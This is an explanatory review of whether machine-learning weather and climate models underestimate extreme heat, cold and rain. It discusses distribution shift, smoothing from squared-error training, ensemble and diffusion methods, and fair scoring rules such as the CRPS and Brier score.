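# Do machine-learning weather and climate models underestimate extreme heat, cold and rain in a changing climate?

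## Extremes, shifting climates and models that learn from past weather

Machine-learning weather and climate models predict the state of the atmosphere with rules fitted to past weather. For more than half a century, forecasts and climate projections came instead from physics-based models, which step the equations of atmospheric motion forward in time and approximate whatever is too small to calculate. Since 2022, machine-learning models have matched or beaten physics-based models on most standard accuracy scores with a thousandth or less of the computing, and some weather services now run both. It is still unclear how well machine-learning models predict rare weather. A model trained only on the last few decades might make the hottest afternoons, the coldest nights and the heaviest downpours too infrequent or too mild, and a warming climate keeps producing weather that those decades did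 not contain.

Whether machine-learning models underestimate extremes depends a good deal on what they are used for. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and concluded that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events, although the evidence on records is narrow. In the same autumn, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that learned models clearly beat the leading physics-based system on heat over land, including record heat, in every region they examined. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Wessel and colleagues scored sets of many forecasts for the same day, while the earlier studies of records had mostly scored one forecast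 at a time. Neither finding settles whether a learned model can simulate a century of weather with the right number of heatwaves.

### How the two kinds of model make a forecast

Both kinds of model normally start from an estimate of present conditions, called the analysis. Weather services produce it by correcting a forecast made a few hours earlier with the latest measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft, according to *From observations to forecasts* (2026) by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Most studies use ECMWF's physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) as the benchmark.

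A physics-based model starts from the analysis and calculates how wind, pressure, heat and moisture will change over the next few minutes in every cell of a three-dimensional grid. It then repeats the calculation from the result, out to two weeks. The IFS has cells about 9 km wide on 137 levels, according to slides presented by ECMWF (2025). The updraughts in a thundercloud are narrower than that, so the model approximates them with simplified formulas, which have their own errors. But the equations don't change when the temperature passes the highest value ever measured, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record*.

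Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, because the atmosphere is chaotic. ECMWF therefore runs an ensemble: 50 forecasts for the same period, four times a day, whose spread expresses the uncertainty. For years it also ran a single high-resolution forecast, HRES, and most studies of learned models that issue one forecast compare them with HRES. (ECMWF has since done away with HRES as a run apart from the ensemble, as ECMWF (2026) announced in May.)

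A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) describe in *GraphCast*, takes the current state of the global atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state holds 227 quantities at about a million points, some 235 million numbers. The developers trained the network on 39 years of weather, adjusting its 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared error between its predictions and what the atmosphere actually did. To forecast further ahead, GraphCast uses its own output as the new input, so a ten-day forecast has forty steps and takes under a minute on one chip. During training, the developers gradually increased the number of steps from one to twelve, which taught the network to cope with its own errors but also made the maps blurrier at longer range,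 for reasons the next section explains.

ECMWF has built its own learned model, the AIFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a version trained in much the same way on data from 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 onwards. Its grid, at about 36 km and 13 levels, is coarser than the IFS's. This version produces one forecast. Another version, which produces 51 forecasts, has run alongside the physics-based ensemble since July 2025, according to ECMWF (2025).

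Nearly all these models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of past global weather. ECMWF made it by running one fixed version of its forecasting and correction system over decades of old observations, which gives every place a value for every hour, even where there is no weather station. ERA5 is therefore partly model output. Where ERA5 gets an extreme wrong, the models learn the wrong value, and checking them against ERA5 will not reveal the error. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their scoring because of known biases in the ERA5 rain data.

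### What people use learned models for

Forecasting the coming days is the oldest and best-tested use of machine-learning weather and climate models. Anyone can compare these forecasts with what happened. Each forecast also starts from a fresh analysis that includes the current state of the climate, so if Europe is unusually hot and dry this week, the forecast starts from those conditions.

A climate emulator is a learned model that simulates years or decades of weather. Its users want the statistics of that weather, not a forecast for a given date. One example is ACE2, from the research institute Ai2, which works in six-hour steps, as GraphCast does, and receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. A hundred-year run takes about 146,000 steps, each starting from the output of the previous one. The initial weather conditions soon stop mattering, and the simulated climate depends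 on what the network learned and on the outside conditions it receives.

Downscaling turns a coarse climate simulation into a finer local one. A global simulation may give a single number for an area the size of a large city, which is of little help in sizing a storm drain. A downscaling model learns from examples that exist in both coarse and fine versions, then adds plausible local detail to simulations of the future. The physics-based simulation provides the large-scale warming and the learned model only has to provide its local effects, but it has to do so for conditions that were rare or absent in its examples.

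### Extremes, records and return levels

An extreme event is a value far out in the tail of a probability distribution, where rare values lie. In practice, people set a threshold, either the same everywhere (40 °C) or relative to the place (the hottest 1% of days there). A record is a value beyond everything in some earlier period. Van Velthoven and colleagues count a 2022 temperature as a heat record if it exceeds the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2021 for the same location and calendar month, so a mild day in January can be a record.

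Engineers and planners mostly think in return periods. If the hottest day of the year has a 1% chance of exceeding 39.7 °C in any year, then 39.7 °C is the 100-year return level and 100 years is its return period, the average wait between exceedances. The name misleads people, because the chance of at least one such event in 30 years is 26%. The AIFS learned from 44 years of data, which will contain no 100-year event in about 64% of places even if the climate does not change.

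A small error in how hot a model's extremes get can mean a large error in how often they occur. Suppose that a town's hottest day of the year averages 35 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 °C and a bell-shaped distribution. (Real yearly maxima follow slightly different curves, which the section on long simulations covers.) The 100-year level is then 39.7 °C. A model that runs 1 °C too cold puts the 100-year level at 38.7 °C, and its temperatures pass 39.7 °C only once in about 420 years, about a quarter as often as they should.

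### Ways of coming out too low

A single forecast underestimates an extreme when its peak is too low, for example when it predicts 36 °C for Thursday and the temperature reaches 39 °C. This failure is the easiest to see, and most of the published criticism concerns it. It is hard to interpret, because a forecast can be the best possible average of what might happen and still fall short of the most extreme outcome.

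An ensemble has to be judged on its probabilities over many forecasts. If two of 50 forecasts exceed 40 °C, the ensemble gives a 4% chance, and a single heatwave can't show whether that was too low. The ensemble underestimates the risk if, over many occasions when it gave a 4% chance, the event happened 10% of the time. Fifty forecasts can only give probabilities in steps of 2%, so most ensembles will show a zero chance of a very rare event.

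A long simulation that underestimates extremes gives return levels that are too low or return periods that are too long. Its events don't correspond to real dates, so researchers can't check them one by one against observations. They have to compare the tail of the simulated distribution with the observed tail, which comes from a short record.

These faults can occur separately. A model whose single forecasts underestimate every peak may still give reasonable odds of record-breaking weather once its developers retrain it to produce an ensemble. An emulator with excellent five-day forecasts may drift over a simulated decade into a climate with too few hot days.

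### How far conditions can move from the training data

In statistics, a distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which people use it. In weather and climate modelling, the shift changes how often the atmosphere is in particular states, but not the laws of physics. The size of this shift varies.

A local record may be the mildest case of extrapolation. The temperature is new for that place and month, but it may be ordinary a thousand kilometres further south, in which case a global model's training data already include it. A later section covers how much a network can carry over from one region to another.

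Even when the weather is not extreme, a forecast for 2025 is for a warmer climate than the one in the model's training data, which for many models centres on the late 1990s. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined December-to-February forecasts for 2020–2025 from FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, two learned models whose training data ended in 2015 and 2017 respectively. Both were too cold over land on average, and the winters they forecast looked most like those of 15 to 20 years earlier. The error was mainly in the hottest forecasts. Nine days ahead, the hottest tenth of forecasts was 0.91 °C colder than ERA5 for FourCastNet and 0.34 °C colder for Pangu-Weather, while the coldest tenth showed almost no error.

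Landsberg and Barnes ran ACE2 for 1996–2010, years missing from its training data. It too was about 0.35 °C too cold, but its error was larger on the coldest days. They attribute this to its longer training period, over which cold winter days had warmed the most. Giving the model the carbon dioxide concentration did not remove the bias. Because this bias makes extreme cold too severe, a bias towards the past climate does not weaken every kind of extreme.

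The largest shift is to a future climate. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, started ten-day forecasts from every day of 1955, of 2023 and of a simulated 2049 about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023. Typical errors in 2049 were no worse than in 2023, which is impressive for models that had not been trained on such a warm climate. But Pangu-Weather's forecasts cooled by 0.07 °C a day and those of an early AIFS by 0.04 °C, towards the climate of their training data. GraphCast's average temperature held steady only because cooling over land cancelled warming over the oceans. The test was easier in one respect, because the simulated 2049 atmosphere came from the IFS, and both GraphCast and the AIFS had been fine-tuned on IFS data. It also measured average temperature error, which is a poor guide to errors in extremes.

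The shift is already measurable in the past record. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) split ERA5's monthly global averages from 1979 to 2025 into five periods and tested whether the later ones could have come from the same distribution as the first. The evidence against this grew with each period. The test detects a shift but gives little information about how far local extremes have moved.

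### Why a small shift matters, and how fast records now fall

Small changes in the average greatly change how often extremes occur. The table shows the yearly chance of exceeding a fixed high threshold before and after the average of a bell-shaped distribution rises.

| Chance before | Average up by half a standard deviation | Average up by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 39% |
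| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

If the average temperature rises by one standard deviation, a 1-in-100 hot event becomes roughly a 1-in-11 event, and the probability of rarer hot events grows by a larger factor. The same rise cuts the probability of a 1-in-100 cold event to about 0.04%. A learned model that kept to the old distribution would therefore put the probability of the hot event at about a ninth of its true value, while its average was off by only one standard deviation, or 2 °C in the example of the town.

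Records give a way to check this against the real world, because the number expected in a stable climate is known exactly. After *n* years of independent measurements, each year is equally likely to hold the highest value, so the chance that the latest one is a record is 1/*n*, or 5% after 20 years and 1% after 100. A hundred-year series should contain about five records, and a thousand-year series only seven or eight. Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025) explain in *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* that a warming trend increases this chance in proportion to the rate of warming divided by the natural variability. Because the increase depends on the rate of warming, records would become rare again if temperatures levelled off at a high value, although heatwaves would stay frequent.

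Fischer and colleagues define the record ratio as the observed frequency of records divided by the expected frequency, 1/*n*. For all-time daily heat records on land, the ratio was about 4.1 in 2016–2024, reaching 5.5 in 2023 and 6.2 in 2024. In a 75-year series, a ratio of 4.1 means the chance of a record is about 5.5% a year instead of 1.3%. On 62% of the world's land, the hottest day in the series has occurred since 2010. Cold records occurred at about half the expected rate in ERA5 and a fifth of the expected rate in the Berkeley Earth temperature dataset.

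The Pacific Northwest of North America has set a new record for its highest five-day average temperature 14 times in 75 years, compared with about five expected in a stable climate (Fischer, 2025, *How climate change is fuelling record-breaking extreme weather*). In June 2026, France, Germany and Denmark all had their highest temperatures on record (Root, 2026, *Europe's heat wave set records for all-time highs*). Germany reached 41.7 °C, according to the United Nations' information office for the region (UNRIC, *Western Europe records hottest June on record*).

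Rainfall records have risen less. Fischer and colleagues put the ratio for the wettest day at about 1.45 in ERA5 for 2016–2024 and 1.41 in REGEN, a dataset built from rain gauges, for 2015–2023. They advise caution with both figures because gridded rain data are uncertain and the heaviest rain often falls on areas too small for a coarse grid to represent well. Unlike heat, rain also has a heavy-tailed distribution, so the margin by which a new record beats the old one tends to grow over time even in a stable climate, and warming widens it further. This matters for models trained on a short period of past weather.

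## How training on average error lowers the peaks

GraphCast and the single-forecast version of the AIFS were trained to minimise squared error, averaged over places, variables and dates. This lowers the peaks of a forecast even if the climate is stable and the training data are unlimited. It mainly affects models that issue a single forecast for a given date, not an ensemble. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median (the middle outcome) instead of the average. Messori and colleagues note that training on either error can smooth forecasts at longer lead times.

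### Why an average scores best

Suppose that, given Monday's weather, a town has a 30% chance of hot air arriving on Thursday and raising the temperature to 38 °C, and a 70% chance of staying at 30 °C. A forecast of 38 °C has an expected squared error of 44.8, and a forecast of 30 °C has 19.2. A forecast of 32.4 °C, the average of the two temperatures weighted by their probabilities, has the lowest possible expected squared error, 13.4, even though the temperature will not be 32.4 °C in either case.

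The same holds for any set of possible outcomes. The expected squared error of a forecast *x* is the variance of the outcomes plus (*x* − *m*)², where *m* is their average. The forecast affects only the second term, which is zero when *x* equals *m*. Statisticians call *m* the conditional mean because it is the average of the outcomes still possible given what the forecaster knows at the start. Each Monday in the training data is followed by only one Thursday, but over decades similar Mondays lead to different Thursdays, and training pulls the network's output towards the average of those Thursdays.

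This average varies less than the weather does. Any outcome is the sum of the conditional mean and a remainder that nobody could have known on Monday. The remainder averages zero whatever the forecast was, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

variance of the weather = variance of the conditional mean + average remaining variance

The last term is zero only if the forecast is perfect. Otherwise even an ideal conditional-mean forecast has a narrower distribution than the weather, and the difference is greatest in the tail.

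If a forecast explains 80% of the variance in the weather, its standard deviation is √0.8, or 0.894, times that of the weather. In a bell-shaped distribution, the weather's 99th percentile is 2.33 of the weather's standard deviations above the average, or 2.60 of the forecast's. The forecast therefore exceeds that level 0.47% of the time instead of 1%.

| Variance the forecast explains | How often it passes the true 99th percentile | How often it passes the true 99.9th percentile |
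|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 0.85% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 0.47% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.0006% |

The loss looks modest in degrees. If temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the hottest 1% of days are at least 11.6 °C above normal, while the hottest 1% of forecasts are at least 10.4 °C above normal.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, reach the same result through the correlation between forecast and outcome. For a given correlation, squared error is lowest when the forecast's standard deviation equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the real weather. By their formula, a forecast with the full variability of real weather has a squared error only 6% higher than the smoothed version if it explains 80% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.89), but 33% higher at a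 correlation of 0.5 and 100% higher at a correlation of zero. Training therefore rewards smoothing much more in forecasts for next week than in forecasts for tomorrow, because the correlation falls as forecasts reach further ahead.

### A storm in the wrong place

Suppose that a storm will drop 50 mm of rain on one of five neighbouring districts, that nobody can tell which, and that forecasts are scored by their squared error, added up over the five districts. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong district has an error of 5,000, which is 50² for the district that gets the rain and 50² for the district that was forecast to get it. A forecast that picks one district has a one-in-five chance of being right, so its average error is 4,000. A forecast of no rain anywhere has an error of 2,500. A forecast of 10 mm in all five districts has the smallest error of the three, 2,000 (1,600 where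 the storm hits and 100 in each of the others).

Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The forecast with the lowest average error is again the conditional mean, and its peak is a fifth of the real one. A flood service that acts at 30 mm would never act on that forecast. With the sharp forecast, the service would at least have known to expect a dangerous storm nearby, even though the predicted location was wrong.

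The smaller a weather feature is, the less it has to be misplaced before blurring it out gives a lower average error. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature as a wave of height *A*. Misplacing the wave gives a mean squared error of *A*²(1 − cos φ), where φ is the displacement as an angle, with 360° for a full wavelength. Leaving the wave out gives *A*²/2, which is the smaller error once the displacement exceeds a sixth of a wavelength. (The paper puts the break-even point at about half a wavelength, which does not follow from its formula.) A sixth of a wavelength is about 1,300 km for a planetary wave 8,000 km long and 33 km for a rain band 200 km across.

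### Blurring at longer lead times

Researchers measure blurring by splitting a weather map into waves of different lengths and comparing the energy at each length with the energy in ERA5. The variance split applies at each length, so the energy missing from a conditional-mean forecast equals the variance that was unpredictable at that length. Small features become unpredictable first, so the loss should start at short wavelengths and spread to longer ones as the forecast goes on.

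Garg and colleagues ran ten learned models from 30 starting dates. All seven that issue a single forecast lost small-scale energy, despite very different network designs. Garg and colleagues label all seven as trained on squared error, although Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained on absolute error. After one day, these seven models' energy was close to ERA5's. By day 5, less than half was left at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day 15, less than half was left at about 1,300 km. The other three, which were trained to produce ensembles, kept their small-scale energy.

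Other measurements mostly agree. Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their energy at a wavelength of about 1,250 km, although the model's grid points are about 28 km apart. In a coarser version of GraphCast, they saw that training over twelve steps adds to the blurring, because it also minimizes squared error three days ahead, when less is predictable. In *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), GraphCast and Pangu-Weather lost fine detail by days 5 and 10, while HRES stayed stable. FuXi gained energy at small scales, possibly as artificial noise, but Garg and colleagues count it among the models that lose energy, so the result for a given model can depend on how researchers measure it.

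Some models also forecast fewer extremes at longer lead times. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted how often single forecasts for 2020 exceeded the local wind record, among 4.6 million combinations of place and time on land. FuXi's count fell from 1,096 at two days ahead to 795 at five days and 38 at ten. Between two and ten days, GraphCast's count fell from 1,210 to 681, but Pangu-Weather's rose slightly, from 1,344 to 1,452. The count for HRES, which never averages over possible futures, rose from 4,438 to 4,681. ERA5 contained 2,676 cases, so HRES forecast too many by that measure.

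### Correcting the energy at each scale

Subich and colleagues, who work at Canada's environment ministry, wanted a single forecast that stays sharp. At any given scale, squared error has two parts:

(*a* − *b*)² + 2*ab*(1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the amplitude of the forecast, *b* is the amplitude of the real weather, and *c* is the coherence, which measures how well the forecast's waves line up with the real ones. If *c* is below one, a model can reduce the second part by making *a* smaller, which blurs the forecast. Subich and colleagues replaced *ab* in the second part with the larger of *a*² and *b*². Making *a* smaller than *b* then no longer reduces the second part, and the error is lowest at *a* = *b*, however poor the coherence.

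They continued GraphCast's training with this new loss for about 26 days of computing on one graphics chip, compared with about a year to train such a model from scratch. In five-day forecasts of Hurricane Ian, the strongest Atlantic hurricane of 2022, the old and new versions both placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position, but only the old one made it unrealistically weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the old version's winds became increasingly too weak as the forecast ran longer, while the new version's stayed as strong as those in ECMWF's analyses, which are themselves somewhat too weak. The new version also predicted extreme surface winds at weather stations better. Temperature extremes were already realistic in the old version. This is consistent with the double penalty, because temperature fields are smoother than wind fields, so a small displacement adds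 less error.

Retraining reportedly improved the model's effective resolution, the finest scale at which a forecast is still realistic, from 1,250 km to 160 km. The two figures use different criteria. The first is the scale at which the original model starts to have too little energy, and the second is the scale at which the retrained model starts to have too much. In long-range forecasts, the retrained model adds small-scale noise, which could create false local peaks.

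### Training an ensemble on its spread

Another approach is to have the network produce several forecasts and train it on a score for the whole set. Starting a squared-error model from many slightly different initial states does not achieve this, because every member is still smooth and the spread tends to be too small. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, instead trained a version of ECMWF's learned model on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a forecast distribution with the single outcome. For two forecasts *x*₁ and *x*₂ and an outcome *y*, the form that corrects for the small number of forecasts is

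(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*| − |*x*₁ − *x*₂|) / 2

The first two terms reward forecasts close to the outcome, and the third rewards forecasts that differ from each other. In the storm example, each district has a one-in-five chance of 50 mm. If both members predict the average of 10 mm, the expected score is 16. If each member predicts 50 mm one time in five and no rain otherwise, the expected score is 8. Lower scores are better, so the blurred forecast no longer has the advantage.

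If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the formula gives a score of zero whatever the other predicts. Lang and colleagues therefore mixed in 5% of the ordinary CRPS, which does not have this fault. Their network receives random numbers along with the weather data, so each run gives a different forecast. In training, it produced only two or four forecasts at a time.

The squared-error AIFS lost small-scale energy throughout the forecast, while the CRPS version kept a nearly constant amount out to 15 days. In an early CRPS version, small-scale energy built up and spread to larger scales. The developers fixed this by removing fine detail from the reference state the network uses at each step. The final model beat the physics-based IFS ensemble on most variables, but outside the tropics its spread was too large for some of them. Lang and colleagues did not score extremes separately.

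The evidence on extremes is more direct for Google's WeatherNext 2, which was also trained on the CRPS. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares WeatherNext 2's underlying model, FGN, with GenCast, Google's earlier ensemble model. FGN had the better CRPS for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average. For deciding whether to protect against the most extreme 0.01% of values, it was as useful as GenCast for heat and more useful for wind. FGN may have too much energy at small scales, rather than too little. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), an evaluation on tropical cyclones, it had more small-scale energy than the HRES analysis (the starting state of the HRES forecast) for both wind and pressure, and the excess for pressure grew with lead time.

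### Generating one possible future at a time

GenCast is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the current weather, to produce a plausible future state. Different noise gives a different future. The network is trained with squared error, yet its forecasts are sharp because each step predicts the average of only the states that fit the partly denoised map, rather than the average of all possible futures. As the map gets clearer, fewer states fit it.

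ArchesWeatherGen makes its forecast in two steps that closely match the variance split. According to *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026), four networks trained on squared error first produce a smooth average forecast. Another network learns how the real weather differs from that forecast, using flow matching, a method related to diffusion. It then adds random but realistic differences to the forecast.

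Diffusion models do better on extremes than you would expect from models that forecast a single average. In the tests in *GenCast* (2023), the model's forecasts were more valuable to users than the IFS ensemble's for temperatures in the top 0.01%, extreme cold, strong wind and low pressure. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found that GenCast had only slightly less small-scale energy than ERA5. Garg and colleagues found that Atlas, Nvidia's diffusion model, had too much small-scale energy, and that the excess grew with lead time.

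A correct energy spectrum does not guarantee realistic weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examined GenCast, the ensemble version of the AIFS, and FourCastNet 3, which also learned from the CRPS. All three had realistic energy at each scale but did not transfer it between scales as the real atmosphere does. It is unclear how much this matters for extremes.

Choosing between diffusion and CRPS training also involves a trade-off between sharpness and realistic spread. Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, trained both kinds of ensemble for HRRRCast, a learned model of storms over the United States with a 3 km grid. The CRPS ensemble had more realistic spread for most variables, while the diffusion ensemble had too little. They kept diffusion because it produced sharper and more coherent storms.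 Both ensembles had too little spread for hourly rain and radar reflectivity (the strength of the echo from rain and hail).

### Giving extremes more weight

The most direct remedy is to give errors on extremes more weight in training. *ExtremeCast* (2024) did this with an asymmetric loss, which penalizes a forecast more for falling short of an extreme than for overshooting it. Its model did well on measures of extreme wind, and its average error was close to that of the best machine-learning models.

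In the storm example, if an error counts three times as much where 50 mm fell, the best single forecast for each of the five districts rises from 10 mm to 21 mm. The five forecasts then add up to 107 mm for a storm that drops 50 mm. With a weight of 800, every district gets a forecast of nearly 50 mm, and four of the five are false alarms. The weights move the forecasts away from the mean and towards the extreme without adding any information about where the storm will go.

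Some earlier models for very short-range rain forecasts used weights of up to 800. Carpenter and colleagues chose a maximum of three, which applies in full only to the rarest rain and reflectivity values. Their first formula had no upper limit and led to unrealistically heavy rain. A limit of five clearly distorted the distribution of reflectivity 18 hours ahead, while a limit of three kept it close to the reference. The limit of three still improved forecasts of strong echoes and heavy rain compared with no weighting.

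Giving extreme days more weight in training can also make forecasts of extremes worse. *TailWeather* (2026) used this weighting to train a small network that corrects finished FourCastNet forecasts. At day 7, the correction cut the typical error in surface wind by 30–55%. But the corrected forecasts detected extreme events less well than the originals at every lead time, for every hazard and in every test year. The experiment did not establish why, but extra smoothing would produce both results, since it lowers the average error and flattens the peaks.

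Weighting a score for the whole distribution is safer, because the true distribution still gets the best possible score and exaggeration isn't rewarded. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on British wind speeds with three kinds of statistical model, from simple to very flexible. After ordinary training, none gave reliable probabilities for extreme wind. Adding weight to the tail, or a penalty for unreliable tail probabilities, improved these probabilities but made those for ordinary winds less reliable. In theory, a model that could represent the true distribution would avoid this trade-off, but real models can't, so the weighting determines where their errors fall.

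### Low peaks are not a limit on what a model can predict

Even an ideal conditional-mean forecast underestimates extremes, and its average shortfall grows in proportion to their distance from normal. If it explains 80% of the variance of a bell-shaped distribution, it will on average fall 2 °C short on days that turn out 10 °C above normal, and 3 °C short on days that turn out 15 °C above normal. This shortfall comes from picking out the days that ended up hot, a problem for scoring that the next section discusses. Garg and colleagues report that learned models underestimate records, with an error that grows in proportion to the margin by which the record falls. They interpret this as a limit on extrapolation, but an ideal forecast shows the same pattern without one.

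Averaging physics-based forecasts also lowers their peaks. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found that HRES was hotter than the average of the IFS ensemble in more than 80% of record-heat cases, although both come from the same physics-based system. They argue that it is unfair to compare HRES, which forecasts a single possible future, with a learned model that estimates an average.

A forecast with a lowered peak can still contain a warning. In the 80% example, when a forecast is among the model's hottest 1%, the real temperature passes the true 99th percentile about 53% of the time, 53 times the usual risk. Users can recover much of this warning if they know how the model behaves, but will miss it if they read the forecast as the expected peak.

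The best evidence that the training objective lowers the peaks comes from an experiment with GraphCast. Subich and colleagues kept the network and continued training it on the same data with a different loss, and the hurricanes regained their strength. This shows that GraphCast could produce strong storms all along, but not that it could produce a storm stronger than any in its training data.

Forecasting the conditional mean therefore explains only part of any shortfall. It should lower the peaks very little when the weather is highly predictable. A forecast that explains 95% of the variance should pass the 99th percentile 0.85% of the time, rather than 1%. If a one-day temperature forecast passes it half as often as it should, averaging cannot be the only cause. Averaging also cannot make a model too cold overall, as Landsberg and Barnes found FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather to be, because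 it pulls hot and cold forecasts towards the middle equally.

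## How to score forecasts of rare events fairly

Comparing models only on days when a heatwave occurred is biased, because it leaves out the days when a model forecast a heatwave that never came. Some of the studies that found learned models weaker than HRES on extremes scored them this way.

### Judging forecasts only by the extremes that happened

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A third of the variance was predictable. One forecaster knew the predictable part of each outcome and forecast that value, which is the best possible single forecast. Another did not know it and always forecast zero. An "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations to the best possible forecast every time, so more than 90% of its forecasts fell in the top 5% of the distribution.

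| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist was easily the worst forecaster over all outcomes but the best on the top 5%, because selecting only those outcomes removes all its false alarms. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma: if people judge forecasts only after a disaster, an honest forecaster will look worse than one who always predicts disaster. The same bias occurs outside weather forecasting. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that has sold out of strawberries by midday. On such days the sales forecast will look too low, even if the forecasts are reliable over the year.

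The effect is smaller when the weather is more predictable, but it doesn't go away. If a forecast explains 80% of the variance, adding 0.4 standard deviations to it every day halves the mean squared error on the hottest 5% of days. Over the whole year, the same change raises the error by 80%.

Real forecasts show the same pattern. Wessel and colleagues counted how often record heat exceeded every member of an ensemble forecast. By this count, the IFS ensemble missed 9–16% of records after they statistically corrected it using its past errors, about as few as WeatherNext 2 (9–17%). But three days ahead, the corrected ensemble predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred, which a count of misses doesn't measure.

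### Why an ideal forecast falls further short of worse events

The dilemma also explains why the conditional mean's shortfall grows with the severity of the event, as the previous section noted. Measure temperature in standard deviations from normal, and split the outcome *y*, as before, into the ideal forecast *m* and an unpredictable remainder. If the forecast explains 80% of the variance, *m* has a variance of 0.8 and the remainder 0.2. On days that end up at a given *y*, the two parts contributed on average in proportion to their variances:

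average forecast, given outcome *y* = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) × *y* = 0.8*y*

The ideal forecast therefore falls short by an average of 0.6 standard deviations on days that reach 3 above normal, and by 0.8 on days that reach 4. Individual forecasts scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.4. On most extremely hot days, the unpredictable part of the weather also raised the temperature, and on average it added more on hotter days.

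The formula requires a bell-shaped distribution, but Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that for any distribution, an ideal conditional-mean forecast is on average too low for outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold never shrinks the shortfall. They note that the proof holds for a fixed state of knowledge, while published curves pool many places and dates, so a real curve need not get steadily worse as the threshold rises.

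A growing shortfall therefore can't show whether a model has a ceiling on what it can forecast, but sorting the days by forecast instead of by outcome can. On days when an ideal forecast is 2.4, the outcomes average 2.4. If the same model could never forecast more than 2, the outcomes on days when it forecast 2 would average about 2.3, which would reveal the ceiling.

### Proper scores

A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. The simplest is the Brier score, which applies to an event that either happens or doesn't:

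Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 10%, the expected score is (*p* − 0.1)² + 0.09, which is lowest at a forecast of 10%. If only days with an event are scored, the score is (1 − *p*)² and the best forecast is always 100%. Giving those days extra weight also rewards forecasts that are too high, but less strongly. If they count nine times as much as other days, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by forecasting 50%.

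The Brier score ignores how far a temperature passes the threshold. The CRPS takes this into account by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold *z*:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*y* ≤ *z*])² d*z*

*F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *z*, and the second term is 1 if the outcome *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The score has the same units as the forecast, such as degrees. For a single forecast, it equals the absolute error. For an ensemble, it is the average distance of the members from the outcome, minus half the average distance between members. The "fair" version calculates the second average only over pairs of different members, so that a 64-member ensemble has no built-in advantage over a 50-member one.

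The threshold-weighted CRPS uses the same formula but adds up only the thresholds above a chosen value *t*, such as the local record:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ from *t* upwards of (*F*(*z*) − 1[*y* ≤ *z*])² d*z*

For an ensemble, a shortcut is to raise every member below *t* to *t*, do the same with the outcome, and calculate the ordinary CRPS.

Suppose five members forecast 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The shortcut raises the values below the record to 40, so the members become 40, 40, 40, 41 and 42. Their ten pairs differ by 1 °C on average, and half of that is 0.5. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the members are 2.4 °C away on average, and the score is 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9. If it reaches only 39 °C, the outcome also counts as 40 °C, and the members are 0.6 °C away on average. The score is then 0.1, a small penalty for giving some chance to a record that didn't happen.

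The next table compares this ensemble with versions that are 3 °C hotter and 3 °C colder.

| Members | Score if 43 °C occurs | Score if 39 °C occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 38 to 42 °C | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 41 to 45 °C | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 35 to 39 °C | 3.0 | 0 |

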